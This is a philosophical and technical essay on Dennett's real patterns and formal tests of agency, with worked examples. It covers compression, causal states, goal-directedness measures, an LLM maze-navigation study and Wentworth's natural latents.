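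Richard Rorty held that the pattern is only in the eyes of the people who see it. Dennett asks how Rorty would then distinguish psychology from astrology, which also has devoted users and an elaborate system. Dennett's own answer is that nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrological patterns.

Donald Davidson's view was the closest to Dennett's. Both took beliefs to be real because there is a real order in what people do and say, whether or not anything in the brain resembles a sentence. Davidson granted that two interpretations of the same person could be equally good, but he compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thought that two equally good interpretations could conflict.

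### Two interpretations of Ella

In his example, Brown and Jones have similar accounts of what a woman called Ella believes and wants, but the accounts differ on some points. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she will not. If she does, Brown seems to have understood her better. But Jones has correctly predicted other things that Brown got wrong, such as whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Each treats his own failures as noise, and neither can find a pattern in them that would let him improve his account.

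Details from Ella's last moments would no doubt have favoured Brown. Dennett replies that anyone who looks at such details has left the intentional stance for a lower one. He accepts that some interpretations can be refuted, such as the claim that Ella thought the bullets were chocolates in foil. But two compact and reliable accounts could disagree about a crucial case, and there would be no deeper fact about which one gave her real beliefs. In that situation, he concludes, "the choice of a pattern would indeed be up to the observer".

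Someone who listened to both Brown and Jones could predict Ella better than either man does. Suppose the men agree on nine predictions out of ten and are right 95% of the time when they agree, and that each is right half the time when they disagree. Each man is then right 90.5% of the time. The listener also knows which predictions to doubt, which reduces her average uncertainty about what Ella will do from 0.45 bits to 0.36. So the data contain a better pattern than Brown's or Jones's. But this pattern combines two contradictory accounts of Ella's mind and isn't a third account of it, so the best way to predict someone need not be a coherent account of what she believes.

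The example is also less relevant to agency than it might seem, because Brown and Jones both describe Ella as having beliefs and desires, which makes her an agent on either account. In this case, Dennett leaves the observer to decide what she believes, which is a separate matter from whether to describe her as an agent or as a collection of cells or particles.

### Whether the criterion favours a level

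On that choice, Dennett says that predictions from the physical stance take precedence over those from the design stance, which take precedence over those from the intentional stance, but that the more reliable stances usually take too much effort to use. His criterion does not rank accuracy against ease of use. It requires only that a description be shorter than the bit map, and descriptions at many levels can meet that requirement. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objected that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for Dennett's purpose. The notion does exclude some descriptions, though, because one that is no shorter than the bit map fails for every observer.

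A more serious difficulty is that the result depends on which data we choose to describe. A list of Ella's beliefs comes nowhere near reproducing the positions of all the particles in her body, but it may considerably shorten a list of her actions, such as ordering the steak or leaving the room. But to list her actions, we must already have described her as someone who acts. Dennett draws the two interpretations of Ella as patterns of dots, and he says the dots stand for beliefs and the like, not for movements, cells or atoms. Compression cannot show that actions were the right thing to record, even if it shows that her beliefs bring order to them.

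Millhouse raised a related problem in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2021). Dennett treats a high-level model as a compressed record of a system's fine-grained behaviour, and Millhouse argues that data scientists' practice undermines this view. In an ordinary scientific model, for example, pressure, volume and temperature describe a gas of some 10²³ particles quite well, but nobody can recover the particles' positions from them. Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, calls scientific patterns "lossy" for this reason.

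Ladyman also thinks that the Game of Life is a misleading model of nature, because its cells provide a bit map that everyone accepts and physics has no equivalent. Nobody has combined the most fundamental theories in physics, the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity. Ladyman concludes that science has no single privileged level of description and no single ladder of levels. An iron bar, for instance, is continuous in one successful theory and a lattice of atoms in another. Our purposes influence which theory we use, but whether it works depends on the world. We can treat a planet as a particle for some calculations, but classical mechanics is useless for electrons whatever our purpose.

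The notion of a pattern also gives little guidance about which vocabulary to use. In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, Wallace (2024) argues that real patterns only partly explain how physicists can describe the same thing as particles and as a continuous material. He suggests that the rest of the explanation is that mathematical structure comes first and the list of things that exist comes second. A thermostat shows what this could mean for agents. An account of its switch and an account of what it wants can have the same structure and yield the same predictions. If so, they describe one pattern, and the fact that the pattern is real is no reason to prefer the language of wanting. Dennett could accept this for thermostats and say that people are different, because nobody has a mechanical description of a person that is nearly as short as the description in terms of wants.

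### Patterns that nothing cheaper can replace

James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter definition in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, quotes it in full. Simplified a little, it makes a pattern real if

1. it supports predictions beyond the data in which someone found it;
2. it carries information more economically than the bit map; and
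3. no physically possible device could make the same predictions from another real pattern at a lower cost.

Ladyman and Ross use a measure called "logical depth", which is roughly the amount of computation needed to get from a short description to the data. This measure suits the chess player in the Game of Life, because describing it as a chess player saved computation.

The third condition could help separate people from thermostats. If we can predict what the boiler will do from the switch's position with no more computation than from the thermostat's supposed desires, the desires are redundant, or are just another name for the switch's position. Ella's desires are not redundant. A powerful enough computer might predict her actions from her particles, but this would take far more computation, and only a pattern that took no more computation than her desires could make them redundant.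 Her particles are also real, because they support predictions that her desires do not, such as how quickly a cut on her hand will bleed. The definition therefore removes some unnecessary talk of agents without privileging one level of description.

Suñé and Martínez agree with the aim of excluding redundant patterns, but they construct a model in which the definition fails to exclude one. They propose a different definition based on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces one string given another string as input. For example, a program that reproduces a recording of a conversation can be shorter if it can use statistics about how people speak. We can similarly ask whether a pattern adds any information about the data once we have the other patterns.

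This measure counts bits but not the effort of calculation, so it may make agents dispensable. If the patterns we already have include the complete physical state of Ella and her surroundings, along with the laws, then a short program could in principle derive her actions from them, however long it took to run. Her beliefs would save almost no bits. Whether agents are indispensable then depends on whether we already have the complete physical description and, if we do, on whether the effort of calculation counts. A being that could calculate without effort, such as Dennett's Martians, would not need Ella's beliefs.

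McAllister complains that Ladyman and Ross's third condition relies on current physics to determine which devices are possible, although the definition is meant to establish what the world contains. He also reads the condition as allowing only one real pattern in any data set, and says they don't justify this limit. His complaint about physics is fair if we want a definition that assumes nothing about the world, though few scientists would ask for one. The limit to one pattern doesn't seem to follow, because a pattern that takes less computation disqualifies another only if it yields the same predictions.

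### The simplicity of the interpretation

In *Really Real Patterns* (2021), Millhouse asks how much work we must do to read a pattern into a physical system. To treat a machine as a chess player, we need a scheme that matches its physical states to positions and moves. We can write the scheme as a computer program, and the shorter the program, the stronger the case that the pattern is really in the machine. According to *Geometry Matters*, the scheme is simpler when physical states that stand for the same thing are similar to one another and differ from those that stand for something else.

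The proposal deals well with spurious patterns. We could interpret the vibrations of a stone's atoms as a game of chess by making a table that matches each successive state of the stone to the next position in a game. But the table would have to contain the whole game, so the chess would come from our interpretation rather than from the stone. Millhouse gives the example of a brain scan that seemed to show activity in a dead salmon, according to the Santa Fe Institute, where he was a fellow. He thinks people are on a "hair-trigger" for finding patterns, and he wants scientists to notice how much interpreting they do.

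For agents, though, measuring the length of the scheme gives mixed results. A scheme for reading beliefs into a thermostat is extremely short: if the switch is closed, the thermostat believes that the room is too cold. A scheme for reading the desire to be on the roof from the brain of Quine's cat might be very long, if the physiological states involved are as varied as Quine thought. By this measure alone, the belief would belong to the thermostat more than the desire belongs to the cat. We could shorten the cat's scheme by starting from its behaviour instead of its brain, but then the answer would depend on which physical states we choose to interpret.

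### Whether every pattern is real

McAllister argues that all these attempts to separate real patterns from bogus ones fail, so that if any pattern is real, all of them are. He begins from the fact that we can write any set of data *E* as a pattern *A* plus a remainder *R*:

E = A + R.

We can describe a data set as any pattern plus a remainder, as long as we choose the remainder to fit. Scientists often find several patterns in the same data. In measurements of sea height, oceanographers find a bulge of about 20 kilometres at the equator, due to the Earth's rotation. They also find that the sea is some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because mass is unevenly distributed inside the Earth. The Pacific end of the Panama Canal is about 0.2 metres higher than the Atlantic end, and McAllister attributes differences on this scale to tides, currents, winds and the like. An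 oceanographer who studies one of these patterns can treat the others as noise.

He then argues against the usual tests. A pattern that fails to predict new data is still present in them, he says, but with more noise, and any limit on the acceptable noise would be arbitrary. He also rejects economy as a test. If a real structure in the world produces the pattern that gives the shortest description of our data, we could change the other causes at work and produce new data that some bogus pattern describes more briefly, even though the structure still has the same effect. He concludes that since the world causes the whole data set, something in the world must cause every component of it.

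That conclusion does not follow. A woman with £5 in her purse has £100 minus £95, even if nobody gave her £100 or took £95 away. Similarly, we can write the heights of the sea as a giant smiling face plus a remainder that contains the same face with its sign reversed. The causes of the sea's heights need not include a cause of the face.

McAllister is also too quick to call every limit on noise arbitrary. If black and white dots are equally common, someone betting on their color gains nothing from a rule that is wrong half the time, and that limit does not depend on anyone's taste. His point about economy is stronger, because which description is shortest does depend on the data, and so on what someone chose to measure and what else was happening at the time. A short description of one set of data is therefore weak evidence that the pattern has a cause of its own.

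Ladyman's remedy is to look for the same thing in several independent kinds of data. Many scientists accepted atoms only after different kinds of experiments had given matching estimates of how many there are in a given amount of a substance. He considers gliders a poor model of real objects partly because they show up in only one kind of data, whereas temperature shows up in many. Intentions might pass this test. A woman's intention to reach for a cup can show in her movements and in what she says she is about to do, and the experiments that predicted monkeys' reaches from their neurons suggest that it could also show in recordings of her brain. A thermostat's "desire" shows only in its switching, unless the setting on its dial counts as a second kind of data.

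In *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, Andersen (2024) thinks that critics who invent "philosophically perverse patterns" misunderstand the purpose of a definition of a pattern. In her view, the definition alone should not decide which particular examples count as patterns. If she is right, calling agents real patterns does not settle which systems are agents, and finding out requires studying each system individually.

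## The view that the best predictor decides

Dennett justified treating people as believers on the ground that it predicts what they do, and several researchers have since tried to turn prediction into an exact test. They have made two proposals, and someone can accept either without the other. The first, about grain, is that the right variables are the coarsest ones that lose no information about the future. The second, about vocabulary, is that a system is an agent if treating it as one predicts its behaviour better than not doing so.

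### The coarsest variables that lose nothing

The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young set out the proposal about grain in 1989. Two complete records of a system's past are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. A causal state is a set of equivalent records. Someone who knows only the causal state can predict the system as well as someone who knows the whole record. Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield proved in 2001 that no coarser variable allows this, and that any other variable that predicts equally well is finer. Despite the name, the definition involves only prediction, not interventions.

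Suppose a nurse always works night shifts in pairs. Whenever she is not halfway through a pair, she tosses a coin to decide whether to start one that evening. There are more than two million possible records of her first 30 nights, but only two causal states, "halfway through a pair" and "not halfway through". Knowing that she worked last night is not enough to identify the state, because that shift could have been the first or second of a pair. She is halfway through a pair on a third of evenings, so keeping track of the causal state takes an average of 0.92 bits.

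A machine that randomly prints either a pair of ones or a single zero has the same two causal states. We therefore cannot use the proposal to determine whether a rota belongs to someone who makes decisions. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) use a concept similar to causal states for systems that receive inputs. They treat two histories as the same if the system would respond in the same way to any future inputs after either one. They too leave open whether to describe the system in terms of goals.

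The coarsest variables also depend on what we want to predict, just as the best compression depends on which data we choose to compress. Shalizi and Cristopher Moore argued that the large-scale states of thermodynamics are causal states. They considered these states partly subjective, because observers choose which quantities to measure, and partly objective, because the system's dynamics then determine which grouping predicts those quantities best. If we choose to measure every particle, and every exact arrangement leads to a different future, we cannot merge any states without losing predictive information. The coarsest description that loses nothing is then microphysics.

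### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, took up the question of vocabulary. They compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A "device" is a rule that takes inputs to outputs. An "agent" is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. They give each kind a prior probability of one half and apply Bayes' rule:

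P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the weighted average of the probability of the observed behaviour over the possible agents, and M_d is the same average over the possible devices.

They illustrate the idea with a stone, a thermostat and a Go program. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain its curved path, so Newton's laws explain its motion better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that plays well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this network is an enormous list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is very short.

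They then tested the method on a triangle that moves around a small maze containing four coloured balloons. The possible agents had four goals, one for each balloon. The possible devices reacted only to their last move and to whatever was in front of them, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ different rules. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than a hundred million to one that it was a device. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. When it moved at random, the method gave a 92% probability that it was a device, although neither explanation fitted well.

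These odds depend heavily on which agents the observer considers. In one run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned round and went to the green one. The odds were hundreds of trillions to one in favour of an agent if the possible agents could switch goals, but about a trillion to one in favour of a device if they had to keep a single goal throughout. In another run, the triangle followed the walls and counted as a device. Orseau and colleagues admit that one might be tempted to say it wanted to avoid walls, but that was not among the four goals included in the calculation.

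### Scoring a goal in bits

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well a particular goal predicts what a system does. They start with a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. An agent might pursue *U* well or badly, so for every average level of *U* that the system could achieve, they find the most random way of behaving that achieves it. This adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of success. They then select whichever of these ways of behaving best predicts the system, and compare it with guessing:

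MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( log π_m(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". π is the system's actual behaviour, and E_π is an average over that behaviour. Each *D* is a decision, Pa_D is the information available when the system makes it, and |dom(D)| is the number of possible actions. The maximum is over the behaviours π_m predicted from the goal. The score is in bits if the logarithms are base 2.

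Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is always on the left. She goes left 90% of the time. The best prediction from the goal of getting cheese is that she will go left with a probability of 0.9, while a guesser gives each action a probability of 0.5. Her score is

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

A mouse who always went left would score 1 bit, the maximum for two actions, and one who chose at random would score 0.

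Now suppose that we distinguish going left along the wall from going left across the open floor, and that the mouse uses both routes equally often. The cheese-seeking mouse takes each left-hand route 45% of the time and still goes right 10% of the time. A guesser gives each of the three actions a probability of one third, so her score becomes

0.9 log₂(0.45 × 3) + 0.1 log₂(0.1 × 3) ≈ 0.22 bits.

She gets the cheese as often as before, but the guesser now expects her to go left two times out of three, so her going left is less impressive. The mouse who goes left or right at random now seems to prefer the right, because she goes there half the time and the guesser expects a third. Dividing "left" into nine routes makes the distortion worse:

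| Actions on the list | Score of the cheese-seeking mouse, for "left" | Score of the random mouse, for "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 0.53 | 0 |
| Two routes left, right | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Nine routes left, right | 0 | 0.74 |

The random mouse also gets each of these scores for the goal "left", because the formula treats avoiding an outcome like seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving a negative score to systems that do worse than chance could fix this. They also acknowledge that the result can depend on how finely we describe actions and outcomes, and they advise reading the result as the evidence that a set of variables provides about a goal.

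We could remove this dependence by replacing the guesser with a mouse who doesn't care about cheese. If such a mouse would go left half the time and divide those trips equally among the routes, the cheese-seeking mouse scores 0.53 however many routes we list. But we would then have to find out what an indifferent mouse would do, perhaps by watching one in an empty maze, which is harder than counting actions. A system that exists only to do one job may also have no indifferent version to watch.

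The score also depends on which outcomes are chosen. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against scoring a language model for goals about the text it writes. They also prove that if a decision affects a later outcome only through an earlier one, the score for the earlier outcome is at least as high as the score for the later one. So if a mouse's choice affects her young only through the cheese, she scores at least as high for getting the cheese as for feeding them, even if she wants the cheese only to feed them.

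Chance is an easy baseline to beat. A reliable thermostat scores a full bit per decision for the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, but the electrician's rule that the switch closes below 20 predicts its behavior just as well. A high score shows that a goal predicts better than guessing. Testing whether it also predicts better than a mechanical description requires a comparison like that of Orseau and colleagues.

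### Martians on Wall Street

Both methods assume a predictor who finds goals useful. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined predictors who don't, in a case Dennett describes in a passage of *True Believers* that Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reprints. In it, some Martians are such good physicists that they can predict the closing value of the Dow Jones days in advance by calculating the path of every particle on Wall Street. We are to them as thermostats are to clever engineers. If having beliefs means being predictable as a believer, it seems that we have none for the Martians, and that we count as believers only to observers who share our limitations.

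Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing "something perfectly objective". If they watched a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by phone, they could predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. But the market would have gone on the same way if he had placed the order with different movements, or if someone else had placed it. A Martian who did not see this would have failed to understand what happened.

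He also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, and they hear her ask her husband whether he is bringing his boss home to dinner and tell him to buy a bottle of wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts this too, but only after calculating, among other things, how the car will brake at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision. The Martian cannot see how the human did so well with so little information.

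The contest shows that the human's method takes little computation, which Nozick could accept. The stockbroker example is a better reply, because it concerns what would have happened if the details had been different, and that does not depend on anyone's computing power. Causal states make this precise. If we want to predict only the market, all the ways of placing the order that affect it equally belong in one group, for Martians as well as for us. However, a Martian could find this group without thinking about beliefs, by calculating what would have followed from other finger movements. A trading program could also have placed the order. The example therefore supports using a coarse-grained description more strongly than it supports describing the order in terms of beliefs.

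Dennett also replies that the Martians could not avoid treating themselves as having beliefs while they observe and predict. That seems right, but it gives them a reason to count themselves as agents, and they would need a further reason to count stockbrokers too.

Maraguat (2010), in *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, thinks that the reply about the stockbroker is only half an answer to physicalism. Dennett has argued that patterns of belief are objective, but a physicalist can grant this and add that the things that fit those patterns are really just particles. Maraguat would complete the answer by arguing that physical patterns are no more objective than the others. A chemist who could not see that an oxidation reaction would still have occurred if the atoms had moved somewhat differently would be missing a pattern in the same way. Even one of Dennett's examples of the physical stance,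 a pot of broth boiling dry, relies on a category that physics does not have. This argument gives beliefs the same standing as broths and oxidation, but a physicalist could reply that those are not fundamental either.

### How much computing the predictor can afford

If only accuracy counts, predictions based on beliefs can at best match the Martians' physics. If effort counts as well, the result depends on how much computing the predictor can do. Orseau and colleagues consider both possibilities. In one version of their method, the prior weight of a device depends only on the length of the computer program that describes it. But a program can contain a goal and a procedure for planning how to reach it, so for any agent there is a "device" that imitates it. The device's program is longer than the agent's description by at most the length of the planner, which is a fixed number of bits. However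 long we watch a system, calling it an agent can never gain more than that number of bits over calling it a device.

In the other version, a program's weight also depends on how long it takes to run. This puts a device that plans at a disadvantage, because planning is slow. But the method doesn't count the time that agent explanations spend planning, so Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on agents for the length of their goals. That may be a sensible correction, but nothing about the system being studied determines that the penalty should be doubled.

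AlphaGo shows why it matters whether we count the computation needed for planning. "It wants to win" is a short description, but using it to predict AlphaGo's next move requires working out which move is best, and most people cannot do that. They can predict little more than that AlphaGo will beat them. Someone with a copy of the network can predict the move quickly by running it, although a description of the network is long. When computation is limited, the agent description may therefore be better for predicting who wins and the mechanical one for predicting the next move.

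For a given amount of resources and a given thing to predict, there can still be a correct answer about which description predicts best, just as a suitcase can in fact be too heavy for a child and light for her mother. But the criterion gives no reason to prefer one amount of resources over another. We could borrow Ladyman and Ross's requirement that no physically possible device could make the same predictions with fewer resources, but nobody has proved that descriptions of people as agents would meet it.

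### A goal for every behaviour

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) raise a more basic problem in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They describe a system by how it would respond to every possible sequence of inputs and ask which beliefs and goals would make that behaviour optimal. For simplicity, they consider only goals of making some event happen at least once.

Every system has at least one such interpretation, on which it believes that nothing it does can affect its chances of reaching its goal. All behaviour is then equally good, including whatever the system actually does. A deterministic system, which never acts at random, also has a more specific interpretation, on which it believes that doing anything other than what it does would ruin its chances for ever. Its behaviour is then the only best one. A stone, for example, could count as perfectly rational if it is interpreted as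 believing that it must fall along a parabola. McGregor and colleagues prove that the systems whose behaviour is the only best one under some combination of beliefs and goal are exactly the deterministic ones.

McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge to the method of Orseau and colleagues, since it means that no special kind of behaviour distinguishes agents. But stating the stone's belief requires describing the parabola, so attributing the belief to the stone does not shorten the description of its motion. A method that gives less weight to goals with long descriptions will give this one very little. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that such a belief will rarely be a useful explanation, and that their framework cannot yet rank interpretations. Their theorem does not refute the predictive criterion, but what the criterion counts as an agent then depends on how we measure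 the simplicity of a goal.

They also find that the beliefs that make sense of someone's behaviour need not be the ones an accurate predictor would hold. Suppose a woman wants a friend to have her spare key by Friday. She posts one, knowing that nine letters in ten arrive, and cannot check whether it got there. If it has arrived, nothing she does now matters, so she should act as if it were lost, and perhaps send another. She thinks the letter probably arrived, but someone who interprets her only from what she does next could conclude that she believes it was lost, because her behaviour fits both beliefs.

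### Consistency instead of prediction

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, interpret a system without comparing predictors of its behaviour. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which someone must act well without seeing the full state of the world. Biehl and Virgo assume that we already know how the system works physically. We then try to match each of its internal states to a belief, which is a set of probabilities for some hidden state of the world. The match is acceptable if the beliefs always change as Bayes' rule requires when the system receives an input, and if the system's output is always the best action given its belief and some goal.

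One of their examples is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1. We can read the number as the machine's confidence that some hidden condition is present. Suppose it is 0, so that the machine is certain the condition is absent. Under the interpretation, the machine's next action gives the condition an even chance of appearing. It then receives a signal that occurs 20% of the time when the condition is present and 60% of the time when it is absent. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should become

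(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25,

and the machine's physical workings do change the number from 0 to 0.25. The same agreement holds for every other number and signal.

This test does not depend on the observer's computing power, so Martians would get the same result as we do. But it is too easy to pass in some ways and too hard in others. A thermostat passes if we read the closed switch as certainty that the room is cold and the open switch as certainty that it is warm. Even a machine with no outputs can have an interpretation on which its "actions" change the hidden state. The beliefs must be consistent but need not be true. People would probably fail, because the test requires exact use of Bayes' rule and perfect choices. Biehl and Virgo offer their definition only as one example of what a precise account could look like. They define an agent as a system together with an interpretation,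 not as a system alone.

### Wants that behaviour cannot reveal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue against trying to find goals either in behaviour or inside a system. Several of their cases vary the example of a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. In one, the maze has no cheese, so looking for it is indistinguishable from wandering. In another, a stone that cannot move replaces the mouse. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way she goes.

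MacDermott and colleagues' formula gives a score of zero whenever nothing the system does can affect the outcome, so the stone does not count as wanting cheese. But it also gives zero to a hungry mouse in a maze without cheese. The score can therefore miss a goal that the mouse has no opportunity to pursue, which is a problem for anyone who reads it as a measure of what the mouse wants.

Two further objections are more fundamental. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and the run is evidence for all three. Experimenters can separate some of these goals by changing the cheese or feeding the mouse first, but there will always be finer distinctions they have not tested. The other objection concerns two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away, she may have lost the scent or be bluffing. To predict her, we have to know what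 she expects her rival to do, which depends on what the rival expects of her. Methods for solving such problems exist, but the work they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Looking inside the system is also difficult, because different mechanisms can produce the same goal and a goal can depend partly on the world outside. A mouse that has learned to find cheese by looking for something yellow may have nothing in its brain that represents cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

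That experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because we could find out which task a network had learned by giving it examples from both tasks and seeing which it sorted correctly. The information is therefore in the weights, even though this classifier could not extract it. The experiment does suggest that we may need to study a network as it processes inputs to learn what its weights are for.

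### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, to find its way to a goal square in mazes that it could see in full as text. The mazes measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and ranged from open grids with no walls to dense labyrinths. For each combination of size and wall density, the researchers generated ten mazes and ran the model ten times on each.

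In the smallest mazes, 97% of the model's moves were on a shortest path to the goal, compared with 79% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model could also handle an intermediate goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Someone who predicted its moves only from the goal in its instructions would have missed this attraction to keys.

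The researchers then looked for the model's beliefs about the maze. They trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to identify what was in each square. The best probe was right about 70% of the time. It placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average, but was poor at locating walls. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% would have been right in the maze the probe reconstructed. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's errors come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than from a failure to aim for the goal.

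But the reconstructed beliefs predicted the model's moves less well than the real maze did. Averaged over the five sizes, about 87% of the moves were best in the real maze, compared with 82.5% in the reconstructed one. The researchers suggest that the probe's single best guess about each position hides the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate positions for the model and the goal, the reconstructions accounted for more of the moves than the real maze did. Some of that improvement is automatic, though, because more moves count as correct when there are more candidates.

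Anyone who has this model's weights is in much the same position as Nozick's Martians, because they can run the model to get the probability of each next move without mentioning goals or beliefs. The rotated mazes provide the kind of evidence Dennett thought the Martians would overlook, since they show that the model does equally well when the particular moves change. The evidence that the reconstructed map guides those moves is weaker. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity as if the goal or the model itself had moved, its choices changed only if they altered every layer of the network at once.

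## The view that different observers converge on the same abstractions

The description that predicts best depends on how much computation an observer can do, so people and Dennett's Martians may get different answers about what is an agent. This would matter less if observers with very different minds used the same coarse variables. If they all reached the same description independently, that would be a reason to call it privileged that did not depend on anyone's purposes.

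### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, the AI alignment researcher Wentworth (2021) proposed that the world lends itself to description through abstractions, by which he meant small summaries of complicated systems. A gear contains a vast number of moving atoms, for example, but we need only its angle to predict the rest of the gearbox. Wentworth wanted to know whether an AI system would share concepts such as "tree" and "car", because people's values concern trees and cars rather than particles.

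*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides the idea into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. The second is that people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind. The third is that a wide variety of learners will come to use roughly the same summaries.

Small summaries are likely to be enough because noise and chaos destroy most details. If balls bounce around in a box for long enough, an observer can learn nothing from their positions about how they started, but their number and total energy stay the same. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review and critique of Wentworth's work, gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse can't predict any effects of the movements of the cat's hairs, but it can predict effects of the cat's position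 and direction. A dog chasing the cat would also need to know the cat's position and direction, although the dog has a different goal.

Wentworth planned to test the hypothesis by calculating the abstractions in simulated worlds and checking whether trained learners found them, but he first needed a definition of an abstraction. In August 2021 he published the Telephone Theorem, about information that passes along a chain of variables, as in the children's game of telephone. The amount of information that later variables carry about the first cannot grow or fall below zero, so it settles at some level. Any information that survives must pass almost perfectly from one variable to the next. He later tried defining abstractions as information that many parts of a system contain, and then as the smallest variable that makes the parts independent. AXRP's podcast interview *Natural Abstractions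 with John Wentworth* (2022) presents this work as a way to understand agency in systems such as bacteria and financial markets. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the most exact version of these ideas.

### Natural latents

A latent is a variable that someone uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Suppose that we observe two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

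1. Given the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
2. We can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Suppose someone throws a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and let the two parts be the first 500 throws and the last 500. The bias is the coin's probability of landing heads. Once we know it, the first batch tells us nothing more about the second, so the bias meets the first condition. It approximately meets the second, because the share of heads in 500 throws has a standard error of at most

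√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.022.

Each batch therefore typically gives the bias to within about 0.02. A single throw gives hardly any evidence about the bias, so the bias would not be a natural latent if each throw counted as a separate part. Wentworth and Lorell also give the example of the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can measure it in any sizeable region, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one region by examining those in a distant one.

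Many systems have no natural latent. Two brothers' heights are correlated, for example. Even if their parents' heights explained the whole correlation, and so met the first condition, nobody could work out the parents' heights from one brother. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if some quantity is always equal in both parts and the parts are independent once we know it. (A causal state also makes a system's past and future independent, but we need only be able to recover it from the past.)

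### Why one observer's variable determines another's

Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, *A* and *B*. If Alice can read *A* off either part, and Bob's *B* makes the parts independent, then *B* determines *A*. When *A* has a finite number of possible values, the proof is short:

1. Alice can read *A* off either part, so there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).
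2. Alice is certain that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are equal. Bob makes the same predictions, so he is certain of it too.
3. Given *B*, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent.
4. Both of these are *A*, so *A* is independent of itself given *B*.
5. Let *p* be the probability that *A* has some value *a*, given that *B* has some value *b*. The probability that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal *a* is p × p, because they are independent. It is also just *p*, because they are the same variable. So p = p², which means that *p* is 0 or 1.
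6. Each value of *B* therefore leaves only one possible value of *A*, so *A* is a function of *B*.

Intuitively, whatever the two parts have in common must show up in *B*, and *A* is something they have in common.

Bob's latent can contain more than Alice's. For example, Alice's latent might be the coin's bias, while Bob's is a list of the first batch of 500 throws. His list makes the two batches independent, since someone who knows the first batch cannot learn anything more from it about the second. Bob can estimate the bias from his list to within about 0.02, but Alice cannot reconstruct the list from the bias. If Bob's latent is also natural, the theorem applies in both directions. The two latents then differ only in how they label the same possibilities, as "a 75% chance of heads" and "odds of three to one" do.

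Alice needs the second condition because Bob could have memorised either batch, and she doesn't know which. She can be sure that his latent determines hers only if she can work hers out from either batch alone.

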